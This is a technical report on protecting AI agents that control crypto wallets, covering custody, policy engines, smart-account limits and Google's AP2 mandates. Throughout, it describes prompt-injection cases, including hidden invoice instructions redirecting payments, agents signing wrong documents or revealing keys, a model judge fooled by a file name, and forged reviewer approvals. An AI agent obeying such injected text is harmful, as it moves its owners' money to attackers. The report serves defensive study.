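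The more serious flaw was that the refresh function accepted numbers from other parties without checking that they belonged to the right mathematical group. A dishonest party could have sent invalid values to learn something about the others' shares. The specification required the check and the library contained code for it, but the refresh function did not call that code.

The other missing check would have confirmed that all parties were using the same session and public key. Coinbase's production systems enforced this elsewhere, so the omission was acceptable there, but it would have been dangerous for outside developers who used the library without those systems. A review of Coinbase's service alone might not have revealed that risk.

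Coinbase fixed both flaws, and Cure53 verified the fixes by 6 January 2025. Heiderich and colleagues also reported seven lesser problems but were positive about the library overall. They gave low priority to the curve that Ethereum uses for signatures, so their review provides less assurance about the firm's kind of wallet than about some other kinds.

### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026 to let AI agents hold stablecoins, pay for online services and trade. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, say that the private keys stay in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Coinbase's infrastructure and do not reach the model. Coinbase also screens transfers and blocks those to US-sanctioned addresses.

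The owner logs in with a one-time code sent by email. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, the owner sets a limit for each payment and each session in the wallet's own interface, and the agent cannot change them.

This arrangement's security depends heavily on who can read the emailed login codes. The firm's agent reads invoices from suppliers, and if the codes arrive in the same inbox, an injected instruction might get the agent to read a code. An attacker could then try to use the code to log in as the owner and raise the limits. The firm should register the wallet to an email account that the agent cannot access.

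Coinbase tells wallet owners who lose access to their email to recover it through their email provider. An attacker who convinces the provider that they own the email account might therefore get control of the wallet as well.

Reppel and Nickerson call the arrangement "true self-custody", and MetaMask uses the same term for agent wallets whose keys are in a server's TEE. Self-custody usually means that owners hold their own keys and can sign without a company's help. With Agentic Wallets, Coinbase runs the signer, so an outage could prevent the owner from paying. Coinbase says users of a related type of wallet can export their keys, and those who did so before an outage could sign elsewhere. The term is more accurate if it means that Coinbase cannot spend the money by itself.

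Outside checks support only some of these claims, and none of those cited here tested the enclave that holds Agentic Wallets' keys. Cantina reviewed a different Coinbase system. Cure53 examined code for threshold signing, a form of multi-party computation (MPC), but *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* advertises Coinbase's newer developer wallets as using "no MPC, no key shards". AWS's account of the signer is detailed, but it comes from Coinbase and its supplier.

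The closest test of an agent is *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (x402warden, 2026), by a pseudonymous researcher who studied Coinbase's older toolkit, AgentKit. The researcher describes telling an agent to send a tiny amount of test ether to a stranger's address. The agent did so without asking for confirmation, and the private key stayed secret. By the researcher's account, Coinbase confirmed the problem, rated it medium severity and paid $2,000.

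The agent received a direct order in the test, so the result does not show that the model would have obeyed the same words in an invoice. Agentic Wallets' spending limits would reduce such a loss, but they do not restrict who receives the money.

### Does a custodian concentrate the risk?

Moving keys to a custodian can replace many small risks with one large one. A thief has to break into 1,000 firms one at a time if each runs its own signer, but a single break-in might be enough if they all use one custodian. Coinbase's design gives each wallet its own data key but encrypts many of these data keys with one KMS key, so an attacker who could misuse the KMS key might gain access to many wallets.

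Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has $5,000 in its operating wallet and a 2% chance each year of losing it to a thief. Together they would expect to lose $100,000 a year, in about 20 separate thefts. If one custodian served all the firms and had a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything, the expected loss would fall to $25,000 a year, but the firms would lose all $5 million at once if the custodian failed.

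With these invented figures, each firm is safer with the custodian, because its own risk falls from 2% to 0.5%. But $5 million attracts more capable attackers than $5,000, so the custodian's risk may rise as it gains customers. A custodian may also be able to reimburse a few victims but not all. Bankr promised to cover the losses from 14 wallets, which is a much smaller commitment than covering every wallet on its platform.

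Defenders of self-custody reply that owners who keep their own keys avoid this shared danger and cannot lose access because a company closes or refuses service. This argument is good for owners who can protect a key and its backups, but weaker for a small firm with no security staff, since losing a key costs as much as having it stolen. An agent that pays bills at any hour also needs a signer that is always online, so the firm cannot lock the key in a safe.

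Split custody answers the objection better. The firm could keep one of three key shares on its own server, give another to a custodian, and store the third offline. The firm's server and the custodian would sign each payment together. A thief who broke into the custodian would get only one share of each customer's key and would still have to attack the firms one by one. If the custodian closed, the firm could move its money by combining its offline share with the one on its server.

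This works only if the custodian cannot install software on the firm's server without review. The custodian also has to check payments itself. If it signs whatever the firm's server sends, an attacker who controls that server does not need to steal the custodian's share.

The firm can keep the agent out of the treasury altogether. Two employees could hold shares of the key on separate devices, with a third share in a bank's safe-deposit box, and sign together when the operating wallet needs more money. Delays of hours would be acceptable for these transfers, and no program the agent can reach would need to request a signature for the treasury's $95,000.

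## How should a signer decide what to sign?

An attacker can steal money without copying the signing key. If an instruction hidden in the paper merchant's invoice leads the model to propose paying the attacker $400, an HSM will sign that payment as long as the request comes through a valid login. The signer is then a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority.

To prevent this, the firm needs a policy engine that examines each transaction before the signer signs it.

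### One payment through the policy engine

Suppose the firm allows payments in one stablecoin to its 20 suppliers, up to $1,000 each and $2,000 a day in total. The paper merchant's $400 payment goes through these steps.

1. The policy engine checks that the request comes from the firm's orchestrator and not from some other program.
2. It decodes the transaction itself instead of relying on the model's description. The network must be Ethereum, the receiving address must be the stablecoin's contract, the amount of ether must be zero, and the data field must call the "transfer" function.
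3. It compares the recipient's whole address with the supplier list.
4. It converts the amount from 400,000,000 units to $400 and compares this with the cap.
5. It adds $400 to the day's total, including payments still in progress.
6. It rejects the request if it is more than a few minutes old, or if the firm has already paid that invoice.
7. It simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state. Apart from the network fee, the only changes should be $400 leaving the wallet and $400 reaching the merchant.
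8. It computes a hash of the transaction's exact bytes and signs an approval that contains this hash and an expiry time.
9. The signer checks the approval, hashes the bytes it has received, and signs the transaction only if the hashes match.

If any check fails or cannot finish, the policy engine refuses the payment.

Step 2 has to limit which functions the agent can call, because some are dangerous even though they don't move money immediately. For example, a token's "approve" function lets another account withdraw tokens later and send them to anyone. Step 3 needs the whole address because attackers create addresses with the same beginning and end as a supplier's.

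The daily total check in step 5 can fail if several requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent nothing today and submits two payments of $1,000 and one of $500 at once. If the policy engine checks all three before recording any, each appears to fit within the $2,000 limit, even though they total $2,500. *AESP* prevents this by reserving part of the budget for each payment in progress and releasing the reservation only if signing fails. Once a signed transaction has left the signer, the amount counts as spent even if nobody has broadcast it, because the agent could still broadcast it.

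In *AESP*, a payment goes through if any of the agent's active policies permits it, so a firm that adds a $500 limit without removing an old $5,000 one has not lowered the maximum payment. *AESP* also requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom. Otherwise, an attacker could loosen the rules and then make a payment that complies with them.

### Tying the approval to exact bytes

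The last two steps prevent an attacker from using the approval for one transaction to get another signed. If the approval contained only an invoice number, someone who controlled the wallet infrastructure could attach the approval to a payment to themselves.

Hashing works only if both programs hash identical bytes, but the same request written as text can have its fields in a different order or contain extra spaces. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts each tool request to one standard form before hashing it, adds a timestamp, and signs the request only if it passes every rule. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. The paper reports that the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and forbidden requests, but a payment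 signer should reject all of them, since an attacker can keep trying. An unsigned Ethereum transaction already has a standard encoding, so the firm can hash it directly.

Algithami proposes a standard record of each policy decision, which would let auditors check how the rules were enforced across different systems.

A signature protects only the terms it covers. Agents often pay for online services by signing an authorisation instead of a full transaction. The authorisation specifies the recipient, the amount, a nonce and a period of validity, so unlike an ordinary Ethereum transaction, it expires. Another company submits it to the blockchain.

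*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 26,653 of these payments, made in the stablecoin USDC on Base. At least 98.7% took a form that anyone holding the signature could have submitted. That person could not redirect the money, because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount. But they could submit the payment early, which can make a paid request look unpaid to the merchant, or delay it until shortly before it expired. The sampled payments typically went through with about five minutes of validity left.

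Someone could also use one payment to claim two orders of the same price if the merchant checks only the payer, payee and amount. You and colleagues tested a remedy, making the payment's nonce a hash of the order's terms, on local copies of the deployed contracts. A payment for one order passed as payment for another in all 300 trials with a random nonce, but never with the hash. The firm and the paper merchant could tie each payment to an invoice in the same way. The sampled payments had a median value of about half a cent, so they are weak evidence of how businesses pay $400 invoices.

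### Why a correct simulation can mislead

A simulation predicts what a transaction would do if it ran immediately. The real transaction runs later, and an attacker may change something on the blockchain in between. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested several defences against this on a private blockchain with 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful.

A fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients stopped 71.4% of the attacks but also refused 16.7% of the legitimate transactions. A simulation combined with rules about recipients and losses stopped 57.9% of the attacks and refused only 2.5% of the legitimate transactions. It missed all 50 attacks in which something changed after the check.

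Ten of those 50 attacks involved payments in a token that charged a fee on each transfer. The attacker set the fee to zero during the check and raised it to between 30% and 90% before the payment went through. The wallet sent exactly the expected amount, but the payee received only 10% to 70% of it.

Ghosh also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, as a judge on about half the scenarios. For each kind of attack, the table shows how many out of five the defences stopped.

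| Attack | Fixed list | Simulation with rules | Model judge | Judge shown the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice payment sent to the attacker | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Payment to a look-alike address | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Trade on a fake exchange | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Exchange's code replaced after the check | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Token's fee raised after the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules combined with the simulation included a list of approved payees, which blocked payment of the misdirected invoices. The simulation did not detect them by itself, because it would have accurately shown $400 going to the attacker's address, which looks much like $400 going to a supplier.

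When the exchange's code changed after the check, the judge stopped three of the five attacks if it saw only the proposed transaction, but approved all five if it also saw a simulation that looked harmless. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate. The simulation was accurate when it ran, so it plausibly gave the judge a reason to trust the trade.

*WalletProbe* (2025) found a similar weakness in all ten browser wallet extensions that offered simulations. An attacker could insert a transaction ahead of the user's, so that the user's transaction had a different result from the one in the preview.

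This danger is greater for trading than for paying invoices. Other people's trades constantly change the price an agent gets, but do not affect a direct transfer of $400 in a well-known stablecoin. The stablecoin's issuer could change its contract or freeze an address, but an outsider ordinarily could not. For trades, Ghosh proposes that the account itself check the final balances and cancel the whole transaction if they are wrong.

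Ghosh designed both the attacks and the proposed defence, so the percentages do not predict how well these methods would work against real attackers.

### Committing to a payload before the agent reads anything

A policy engine can apply a much stricter rule if someone knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign. Sambrook and Sovio built this into a system for signing documents with protected keys. Before the agent starts, its operator computes a hash of the intended document and registers it through a tool the agent cannot use. If the agent later asks for a signature on anything else, the hashes differ and the system refuses in less than a millisecond. An injected instruction cannot affect the operator's hash, because it was registered before the agent read any outside text.

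They tested the system with injected instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL. Two of the attacker's four goals were to make the agent sign the wrong document. The other two were to make it sign an extra document before starting its task and to make it reveal a private key. They paired each goal with each of three ordinary tasks and ran each pair four times on each of three models, for a total of 144 trials. They told the models to follow every instruction they read, so that the results would reflect the protections and not the models' caution.

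Without the protections, 26 of the 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded, and with them none did. The protected system also completed all 10 legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

In 108 of the unprotected trials, the agent used a keystore that never released its keys, and the attacker still got an unwanted signature 18 times. In the other 36, the attacker tried to steal a key from an ordinary file. These attempts failed in the protected system because it had no key file to read.

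The models also had different weaknesses, so a firm that tests one learns little about how another will behave. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 unprotected trials but never revealed the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong document in 1 of 24 trials but revealed the key in 6 of 12. A fourth model followed an injected instruction only once in 48 trials, and the researchers left it out of the total because its own resistance would have hidden the effect of their protections.

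The fall to 0% is not very surprising, because in practice different documents always have different hashes. These attacks could succeed only if the software had a fault. The experiment shows that the researchers built the check correctly, but it doesn't show that such systems resist every kind of attack.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the method on document signing, not payments, but they suggest using it to commit to a payment's recipient and amount before an agent reads the invoice. The firm often has this information already. For example, its staff agreed on a price of $400 when they ordered the paper. The firm can't know the amount of an electricity bill in advance, but it could commit to the recipient and a maximum.

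### The file name that fooled a judge

Sometimes an operator cannot say in advance what the agent should sign, for instance when asking it to handle whatever arrives in an inbox. For these cases, Sambrook and Sovio added a second language model as a judge. It compares the user's original request with the proposed action, including the file's name and size. It receives neither the document nor the agent's explanation, so an attacker cannot use either to persuade it.

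An attacker can still influence the file name. In the researchers' tests with the judge as the only active defence, the user asked for a signature on "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted another file. When the substitute was called "appendix_b.txt", no attack succeeded in 60 trials. When it was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge did not block it in any of 60 trials, and the attacker got a signature in 44 of them, compared with 45 without the judge.

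A payment judge could make the same mistake by accepting an explanation such as "new account for 2026" when a supplier's name appears next to an unfamiliar address. A check against the supplier list would reject the address, whatever name came with it.

The full system asks a person for approval whenever nobody has committed to a document in advance, even if the judge has approved the request. In one set of attacks, this rule stopped 132 requests, all of which the judge had approved.

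The system refused those 132 requests automatically because nobody answered in time. In the tests of legitimate tasks, software approved the requests. The results therefore show that the system asked for approval when it should have, but not that a person would have recognised the attacks.

Using the judge also took longer. The table shows the time per request, excluding the agent's thinking. A TPM is a small security chip in a computer.

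| Where the key was | Fixed checks only | With the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software imitation of an HSM | About 10 milliseconds | About 1.07 seconds |
| TPM | About 350 milliseconds | About 1.41 seconds |

The difference grew when several agents made requests at once. With 20 agents and the software keystore, a request took an average of 0.17 seconds with fixed checks and 23.6 seconds with the judge, which ran on one graphics card and handled requests one at a time. With 20 agents and the TPM, requests took an average of 31 seconds even without the judge, and 67 out of 100 failed because the agents' sessions expired or ran out of permitted signatures.

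A firm that pays a few invoices a day can wait a second for a judge, but a trading agent that signs many transactions a minute would need a faster arrangement or have to rely on fixed checks alone.

### When the attacker controls the reviewer

A firm might instead have a second agent review every request from the first. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that reviewer is compromised. In the paper's system, a supervisor passes a task to a researcher, which collects information. A validator then approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries out approved actions.

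The executor worked on a database of details from 1,000 emails sent within Enron, a former energy company, so the experiment did not involve payments. The researchers used one language model and 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe, and repeated the tests with three seeds, the starting numbers for a model's random choices.

In the main attack, a program that forged approvals replaced the validator. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe action. When the executor also required a signed token for each task and checked the action against a separate policy, it carried out no unsafe actions, even though the replacement validator still approved them all.

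The first policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so it was bound to block the right ones. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe action went through. This is better evidence, although the same group wrote both the list and the tasks.

The two protections were also tested separately against an attacker who had stolen the secret used to sign tokens. The token alone gave no protection because the attacker could produce valid ones. The policy alone worked as well as both together. This comparison used only one seed, with 60 tasks for each arrangement, but the result follows from the fact that a valid signature shows only that someone had the secret, not that the action is permitted.

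The firm's signer has the same weakness if it relies entirely on the policy engine's signed approval. The firm can limit the damage by also storing the supplier list and the $1,000 cap in the signer and having the signer check them itself. Different administrator accounts should control the two copies.

Safin and colleagues also put a false approval in a document that the researcher would read. This never caused an unsafe action, even without the token and policy. But with those protections, the false approval led the validator to reject 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed false approvals before they reached the validator reduced this to 7.4%. The false approvals were easy to recognise, so the filter might do worse against a more careful attacker. Someone could also use suspicious text to delay the firm's real payments without stealing anything.

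### Rules, judges and people

Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, and an attacker cannot use persuasion to get an exception. But they can check only what somebody thought to write down. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested such rules on an agent that could delete files. The system rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned instructions, and the agent deleted nothing outside the permitted area. But when the harmful request came with valid permission for that area, the agent deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials. The rules worked as written, but they could not determine whether those particular files should be deleted.

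A model judge can sometimes detect risks that rules miss. In Ghosh's tests, it rejected every large trade in which the agent had set no minimum price, because someone could exploit that setting, but it also rejected all the harmless trades with the same setting. A judge is therefore more useful for deciding which payments need a closer look than for approving them.

People can check facts that the firm's programs can't access. An employee can phone the paper merchant to ask whether its address has changed, or count the boxes in the storeroom. But people are slow and easily bored, so the firm should ask them to check only unusual payments.

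The firm could let its rules reject forbidden payments, let a judge hold back suspicious ones that pass, and ask an employee about those. The employee should also approve every new supplier and every change of address. If the judge misses a problem, the rules still limit the loss.

### Approval fatigue and unreadable requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing too many. Suppose the firm receives 200 invoices a month, and one invoice a year is fraudulent. An employee who must approve them all sees 2,400 requests a year, and would be right 2,399 times by approving every one unread. If the system asks only about the three most unusual payments each month, the employee sees 36 requests a year and has more reason to read each one.

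An attacker can cause fatigue by triggering many requests. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype does not limit how many reach a person, which they acknowledge as a weakness. The firm could set a daily maximum and suspend an agent that reaches it.

People also struggle to understand what they are signing. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When approving a request, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at the network or the expiry time. Most trusted a request because the wallet or website looked familiar.

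In one study, 30 people viewed simulated wallet screens. 40% said they would sign a phishing request, which was designed to trick the user, and 43% said they would sign an ordinary request to spend tokens. They were also almost as confident about the phishing request, at 3.80 out of 5 compared with 3.97. The sample is small, but the results give little reason to think that people can reliably tell the two apart on such screens.

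Qin and Duan built a decoder that translates signing requests into plain language and points out risks. In a study of 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those who used an ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less demanding. The study lasted a single session, so it did not test whether people would still read the explanations after months of routine approvals.

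A clear screen can also omit important information. You et al. tested MetaMask with payments sent through a forwarding contract, which immediately passes the money to the merchant. The wallet displayed the contract's address as the recipient and did not name the merchant. When the researchers changed the order being paid for, the only visible difference was in the nonce, a long number that a person cannot interpret. They propose that wallets receive the terms of the purchase with the request, check that the nonce matches them, and display the merchant, amount and order.

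The firm's approval screen could show the supplier's name, "$400", the invoice number, and whether the address has changed since the last payment. A program outside the agent should produce this description from the exact bytes the signer will receive. If an attacker controls that program, as in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, people may approve one transaction while reading a description of another.

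### Invoice frauds that satisfy every rule

The firm's rules stop payments to strangers, but several kinds of invoice fraud do not involve a stranger's address.

| Fraud | Do the payment rules stop it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction names the attacker's address | Yes | The supplier list |
| The invoice asks for $900 instead of $400 | No | The purchase order |
| The paper never arrived | No | The delivery record |
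| The merchant bills one delivery twice, with different invoice numbers | No | The total already paid for that order |
| Every invoice is $20 too high | No | The agreed prices |
| An email from the merchant's hijacked account gives a new address | Only until an employee updates the list | A call to a number the firm already had |

The supplier list limits who can profit from fraud. An outsider who raises the paper merchant's invoice to $900 gains nothing unless they can also get the money from the merchant. Most of the remaining frauds therefore require a dishonest supplier, or someone who has taken over a supplier's email or wallet. The firm knows who its suppliers are and can demand a refund or go to court, which it could not do if the money had gone to an anonymous address.

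Small overcharges are hard to stop because each payment looks reasonable. Ghosh tested a similar attack on a trading agent. Each trade lost about 1.8%, within the 3% the rules allowed, and the attack succeeded in nine out of ten attempts. A total loss budget of $5,000 limited the attacker to between $4,530 and $4,760 each time, compared with as much as $10,800 without it. The budget covered only one session, so an attacker could take more in later sessions. The firm's daily limit has the same weakness, so the firm should add a monthly limit for each supplier.

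Matching each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record would catch most of the frauds in the table. An ordinary program can do this if the records contain the supplier, the quantity and the agreed price. The policy engine would then approve $400 because the firm had ordered and received $400 worth of paper, and the invoice would only prompt the payment. The agent must not be able to create or edit these records, because an injected instruction could otherwise make it create a purchase order and delivery record to match a false invoice.

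## What limits can the wallet enforce by itself?

If an attacker controls the firm's model, orchestrator and policy engine, and can get the signer to sign anything with the operating wallet's key, none of the firm's own checks work any more. A limit can still hold if a system or institution outside the firm applies it after the signature arrives. The network of computers that executes the payment does this on Ethereum, and the issuing bank does it for a card.

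### Separate balances

The simplest limit is the wallet's balance, which needs no special code to enforce. The attacker can sign a transfer of $100,000 from the operating wallet, but the stablecoin's contract rejects it because the wallet has only $5,000. The treasury's $95,000 is safe as long as the attacker can't get its key.

The firm can also create a wallet for a single task. If an agent has to buy a market report for $300, the firm can put $300 and a little ether for fees in a new wallet, and collect anything left over afterwards. The firm then pays more fees and has more keys to manage. If all the keys come from one recovery phrase, a thief who copies that phrase gets all the wallets.

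Automatic refills undo the separation between the operating wallet and the treasury. If a program tops up the wallet whenever it is empty, a thief can keep emptying it until the treasury runs out, after 19 refills of $5,000. A person should check where the last $5,000 went before approving each refill.

### Accounts that run code

Unlike an ordinary Ethereum account, a smart account is a contract, so its code can reject a correctly signed request. According to Algithami, standards such as ERC-4337, which defines how these accounts work, separate the authority to make transactions from ownership of a key. The firm can therefore keep the owner's key elsewhere and give its signer a session key, which is temporary and has only part of the account's authority.

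Suppose the operating wallet is a smart account. Its code lets the session key call only the stablecoin's "transfer" function and pay only the 20 suppliers. It also limits the key to $1,000 per payment and $2,000 a day, and these permissions end after 30 days. The paper merchant's $400 payment goes through these steps.

1. The wallet infrastructure writes a user operation, a message that describes what the account should do. The signer signs it with the session key.
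2. A bundler, a service that collects user operations, sends it to the network inside an ordinary transaction. The bundler can delay or drop the operation, but changing it would invalidate the signature.
3. A shared contract called the EntryPoint passes the operation to the account's code, which checks the signature and the key's expiry date.
4. The account's code reads the data field and finds the "transfer" function, the merchant's address and $400. It compares these with the supplier list and the limits.
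5. It adds $400 to the day's total and calls the stablecoin's contract, which moves the tokens.

If any check fails, no tokens move. An attacker who has the session key could try the following.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Send $5,000 to the attacker's address | Fails, because the address is not on the list |
| Let the attacker's address withdraw tokens later | Fails, because the key can call only "transfer" |
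| Add the attacker to the supplier list | Fails, because only the owner's key can change it |
| Pay three suppliers $1,000 each on one day | The third payment fails |
| Pay the paper merchant $900 instead of $400 | Succeeds |

The $900 payment succeeds because the account's code cannot read the firm's purchase orders. The account can also enforce the policy engine's simplest rules, but it cannot check a payment against the firm's records.

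The network executes transactions one after another, so two payments sent at the same time can't together exceed the daily limit, as they could with a careless policy engine. But if the total resets at midnight, an attacker can spend $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this. The firm could also set a fixed total for the whole session and issue a new session key when that amount is spent.

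Putting the rules on a public blockchain has drawbacks. Anyone may be able to read the limits and the suppliers' addresses, and each change to them requires a transaction. A refused operation can also use up the account's ether in network fees.

In MetaMask's proposed server wallet, the enclave enforces the spending limits, so a thief who copied the private key could ignore them. The smart account's limits would still apply to someone who stole a copy of the firm's session key.

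### Signing a payment or only preparing it

Delaroche's two designs for Google Cloud differ in who signs. In the agent-controlled design, the user sends a fixed sum to a wallet whose key the agent's host manages. The agent can then spend without asking until the money runs out. An agent told to swap $500 for a token called UNI could mistakenly sell UNI or buy the wrong token, or it could accept a poor price. Delaroche also warns that a malicious agent could send the money elsewhere and that a thief could break into the host. The prepaid balance limits the loss in each case. To further reduce the risk of misuse, he suggests a contract that restricts how the agent can use the money.

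For most users, he prefers his other design, the transaction-crafter model, in which the agent only drafts transactions. He built a sample agent that sends its drafts to MetaMask for the user to sign.

A firm can use both designs. Its agent could sign supplier payments from the operating wallet but only draft refills from the treasury, which two employees would then sign. Delaroche recommends that wallet tools support both designs, and says this takes little extra work because the tool only has to skip the final signing step.

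### Alchemy's sessions

Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026), a guide from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, describes two ways to give an agent temporary access.

The first is a command-line program for a company's own agents. It creates a key pair on the agent's computer. A person then approves the public key in Alchemy's dashboard, with an expiry time and a list of permitted actions such as sending tokens or signing messages. Another company, Privy by default, holds the wallet's private key. For each request, Alchemy's servers prepare the data and the agent's computer signs it. The request reaches Privy only if the session is still valid.

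This list of actions includes no amounts, so a session that can send tokens can send any number of them. The command for paying online services requires a maximum amount, but whoever runs the command sets it, and that may be the agent.

Alchemy's other product is for apps whose customers delegate to an agent. The customer signs a set of permissions once, and the customer's smart account applies them to a session key.

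| | Command-line session | Session key on a smart account |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies the limits | Alchemy's servers | The account's code |
| Spending cap | None on ordinary transfers | A total for ether or for one token |
| How quickly the owner can cancel it | Immediately | When the network executes a transaction |
| If an attacker controls both Alchemy's servers and the agent's computer | The list of actions may not help | The account still applies the limits |

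Alchemy advises against relying on a change to the account's rules to stop an agent in an emergency, because the agent can keep acting until the network processes the change. It recommends a check before signing, with the account's rules as a second line of defence. This suits the firm because its policy engine can stop a misbehaving agent at once, and the smart account limits the damage if an attacker controls the policy engine.

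The session-key permissions in Alchemy's guide do not include a list of allowed recipients. They can restrict which contracts the key calls, but every stablecoin payment calls the stablecoin's contract, whoever receives the money. A thief with a session key capped at $2,000 could therefore take $2,000. To prevent this, the firm needs account code that also checks the recipient's address.

### Cards and signed mandates

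Card issuers can apply similar limits through virtual cards, which are card numbers created for a particular purpose. The firm could get one for each supplier, with a monthly cap, and the issuer would decline charges from any other merchant. A thief who copied the card number for the paper supplier from the agent's memory could not use it in another shop. The merchant restriction is weaker on a marketplace, where one merchant name can cover thousands of sellers.

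Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the customer's limits in a signed document, called a mandate, for the other companies involved in the payment to check. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes after the customer leaves. If the firm bought its paper this way, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would require roughly the following steps.

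1. An accountant approves an "open" mandate on a trusted screen that no language model controls. The mandate contains the limits and the agent's public key.
2. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for this order. It contains a hash of what the merchant signed, so nobody can use it for a different order.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment details, checks the signatures and compares the closed mandate with the limits in the open one. If they match, it releases a payment credential.
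5. The merchant checks a similar mandate that covers the goods, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker and requires the checks to run in ordinary code. Taking over the agent and the firm's policy engine would not be enough to exceed the limits, because other companies check them.

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* are all optional and include permitted payees, an amount range for each payment, a total budget and a payment frequency. To enforce a budget, a company has to keep track of what the agent has already spent, because a signature contains no information about other payments.

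The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the range for a payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It gives 1000.00 as an example of a budget but doesn't state whether this is in dollars or cents. A company that read it as dollars would allow 100 times as much spending as one that read it as cents.

An important rule that applies only to the agent is that it must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to stop it from making several purchases with one approval. A hijacked agent could ignore the rule, so the companies that check mandates need to keep their own records.

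### Tests of AP2

An attacker can influence a purchase before anyone signs a mandate. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. AP2's signatures could not prevent this, because they protect a purchase only after the agent has proposed it. The customer still had to approve the purchase in this version of AP2, so a high ranking alone did not trigger a payment. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials.

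The limits themselves can also be wrong. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant states in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. A second model is supposed to flag this, but somebody has loosened its instructions, so the user sees no warning and approves the mandate. The merchant then charges $80, with every signature valid and every limit met.

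This attack needs several weaknesses at once, but it shows why an agent shouldn't draft its own limits. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the maximum with the user's own figure, and that the approval screen warn the user if the list of payees is missing. The firm could avoid the problem by having its finance staff write the mandate.

An attacker could also reuse a signed mandate. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated a payment service that checked only signatures and expiry dates, and it stopped none of the mandates that attackers reused or redirected to another merchant. After the researchers added a single-use check and a check on the merchant and task, the service stopped them all, with a delay of about 3.8 milliseconds. This result is unsurprising because the added checks looked for exactly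 the attacks in the test. The test also came before version 0.2, which added defences against reuse.

Those defences may fail if the software has faults. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* reports 14 flaws in the example code that Google published for version 0.2. One is a race condition that could let somebody spend a payment token twice. In a test of such a race, a service running as a single process never allowed a double payment. With two processes, double payments occurred in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between checking the payment and recording it. They occurred in every trial when the requests arrived at exactly the right moments. Other flaws include accepting a cancelled token and failing to enforce the restriction on payees.

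The paper attributes three of the flaws, including the one about payees, to AP2's specification itself. This is debatable, because the specification requires the payee to be on the mandate's list if there is one. The paper bases most of its AP2 findings on code analysis and confirms only one flaw against a running server. In the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда*, Antipov (2026) says that the paper's author notified Google on 6 July 2026 and that the paper had not yet been independently reviewed. A company that writes its own AP2 software might avoid many of these flaws, but one that copies the example code could reproduce them.

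### Approvals that outlast a session

A token approval lets another account withdraw tokens. It remains in force after the session key expires because the token's contract stores the approval. An unlimited approval also covers any money the firm later adds to the wallet.

Suppose the firm had let the session key call any function of the stablecoin's contract. On the key's last day, an attacker could use it to approve their own address for an unlimited amount. No money would move, so a daily limit that counts only transfers would not stop the approval. After the next refill, the attacker could withdraw the money directly through the stablecoin's contract, without running the smart account's code.

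Coinbase lost about $300,000 through token approvals, with no AI agent involved. According to BitDegree's *Coinbase Hit by $300,000 Loss From Token Approval Mistake*, the company's corporate wallet approved a token-swapping contract to spend its tokens, and a trading bot used those approvals to take them. Coinbase cancelled the approvals, moved the remaining funds and said the mistake had not affected customers.

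x402warden warned of the same danger for AI agents in an AgentKit disclosure published on 11 April 2026, claiming that an injected instruction could make an agent grant effectively unlimited approvals. But the published evidence shows only the small transfer of test ether, not an approval. Coinbase reportedly confirmed the finding, but that does not establish that it accepted the claim about approvals, and it does not appear to have published its own account.

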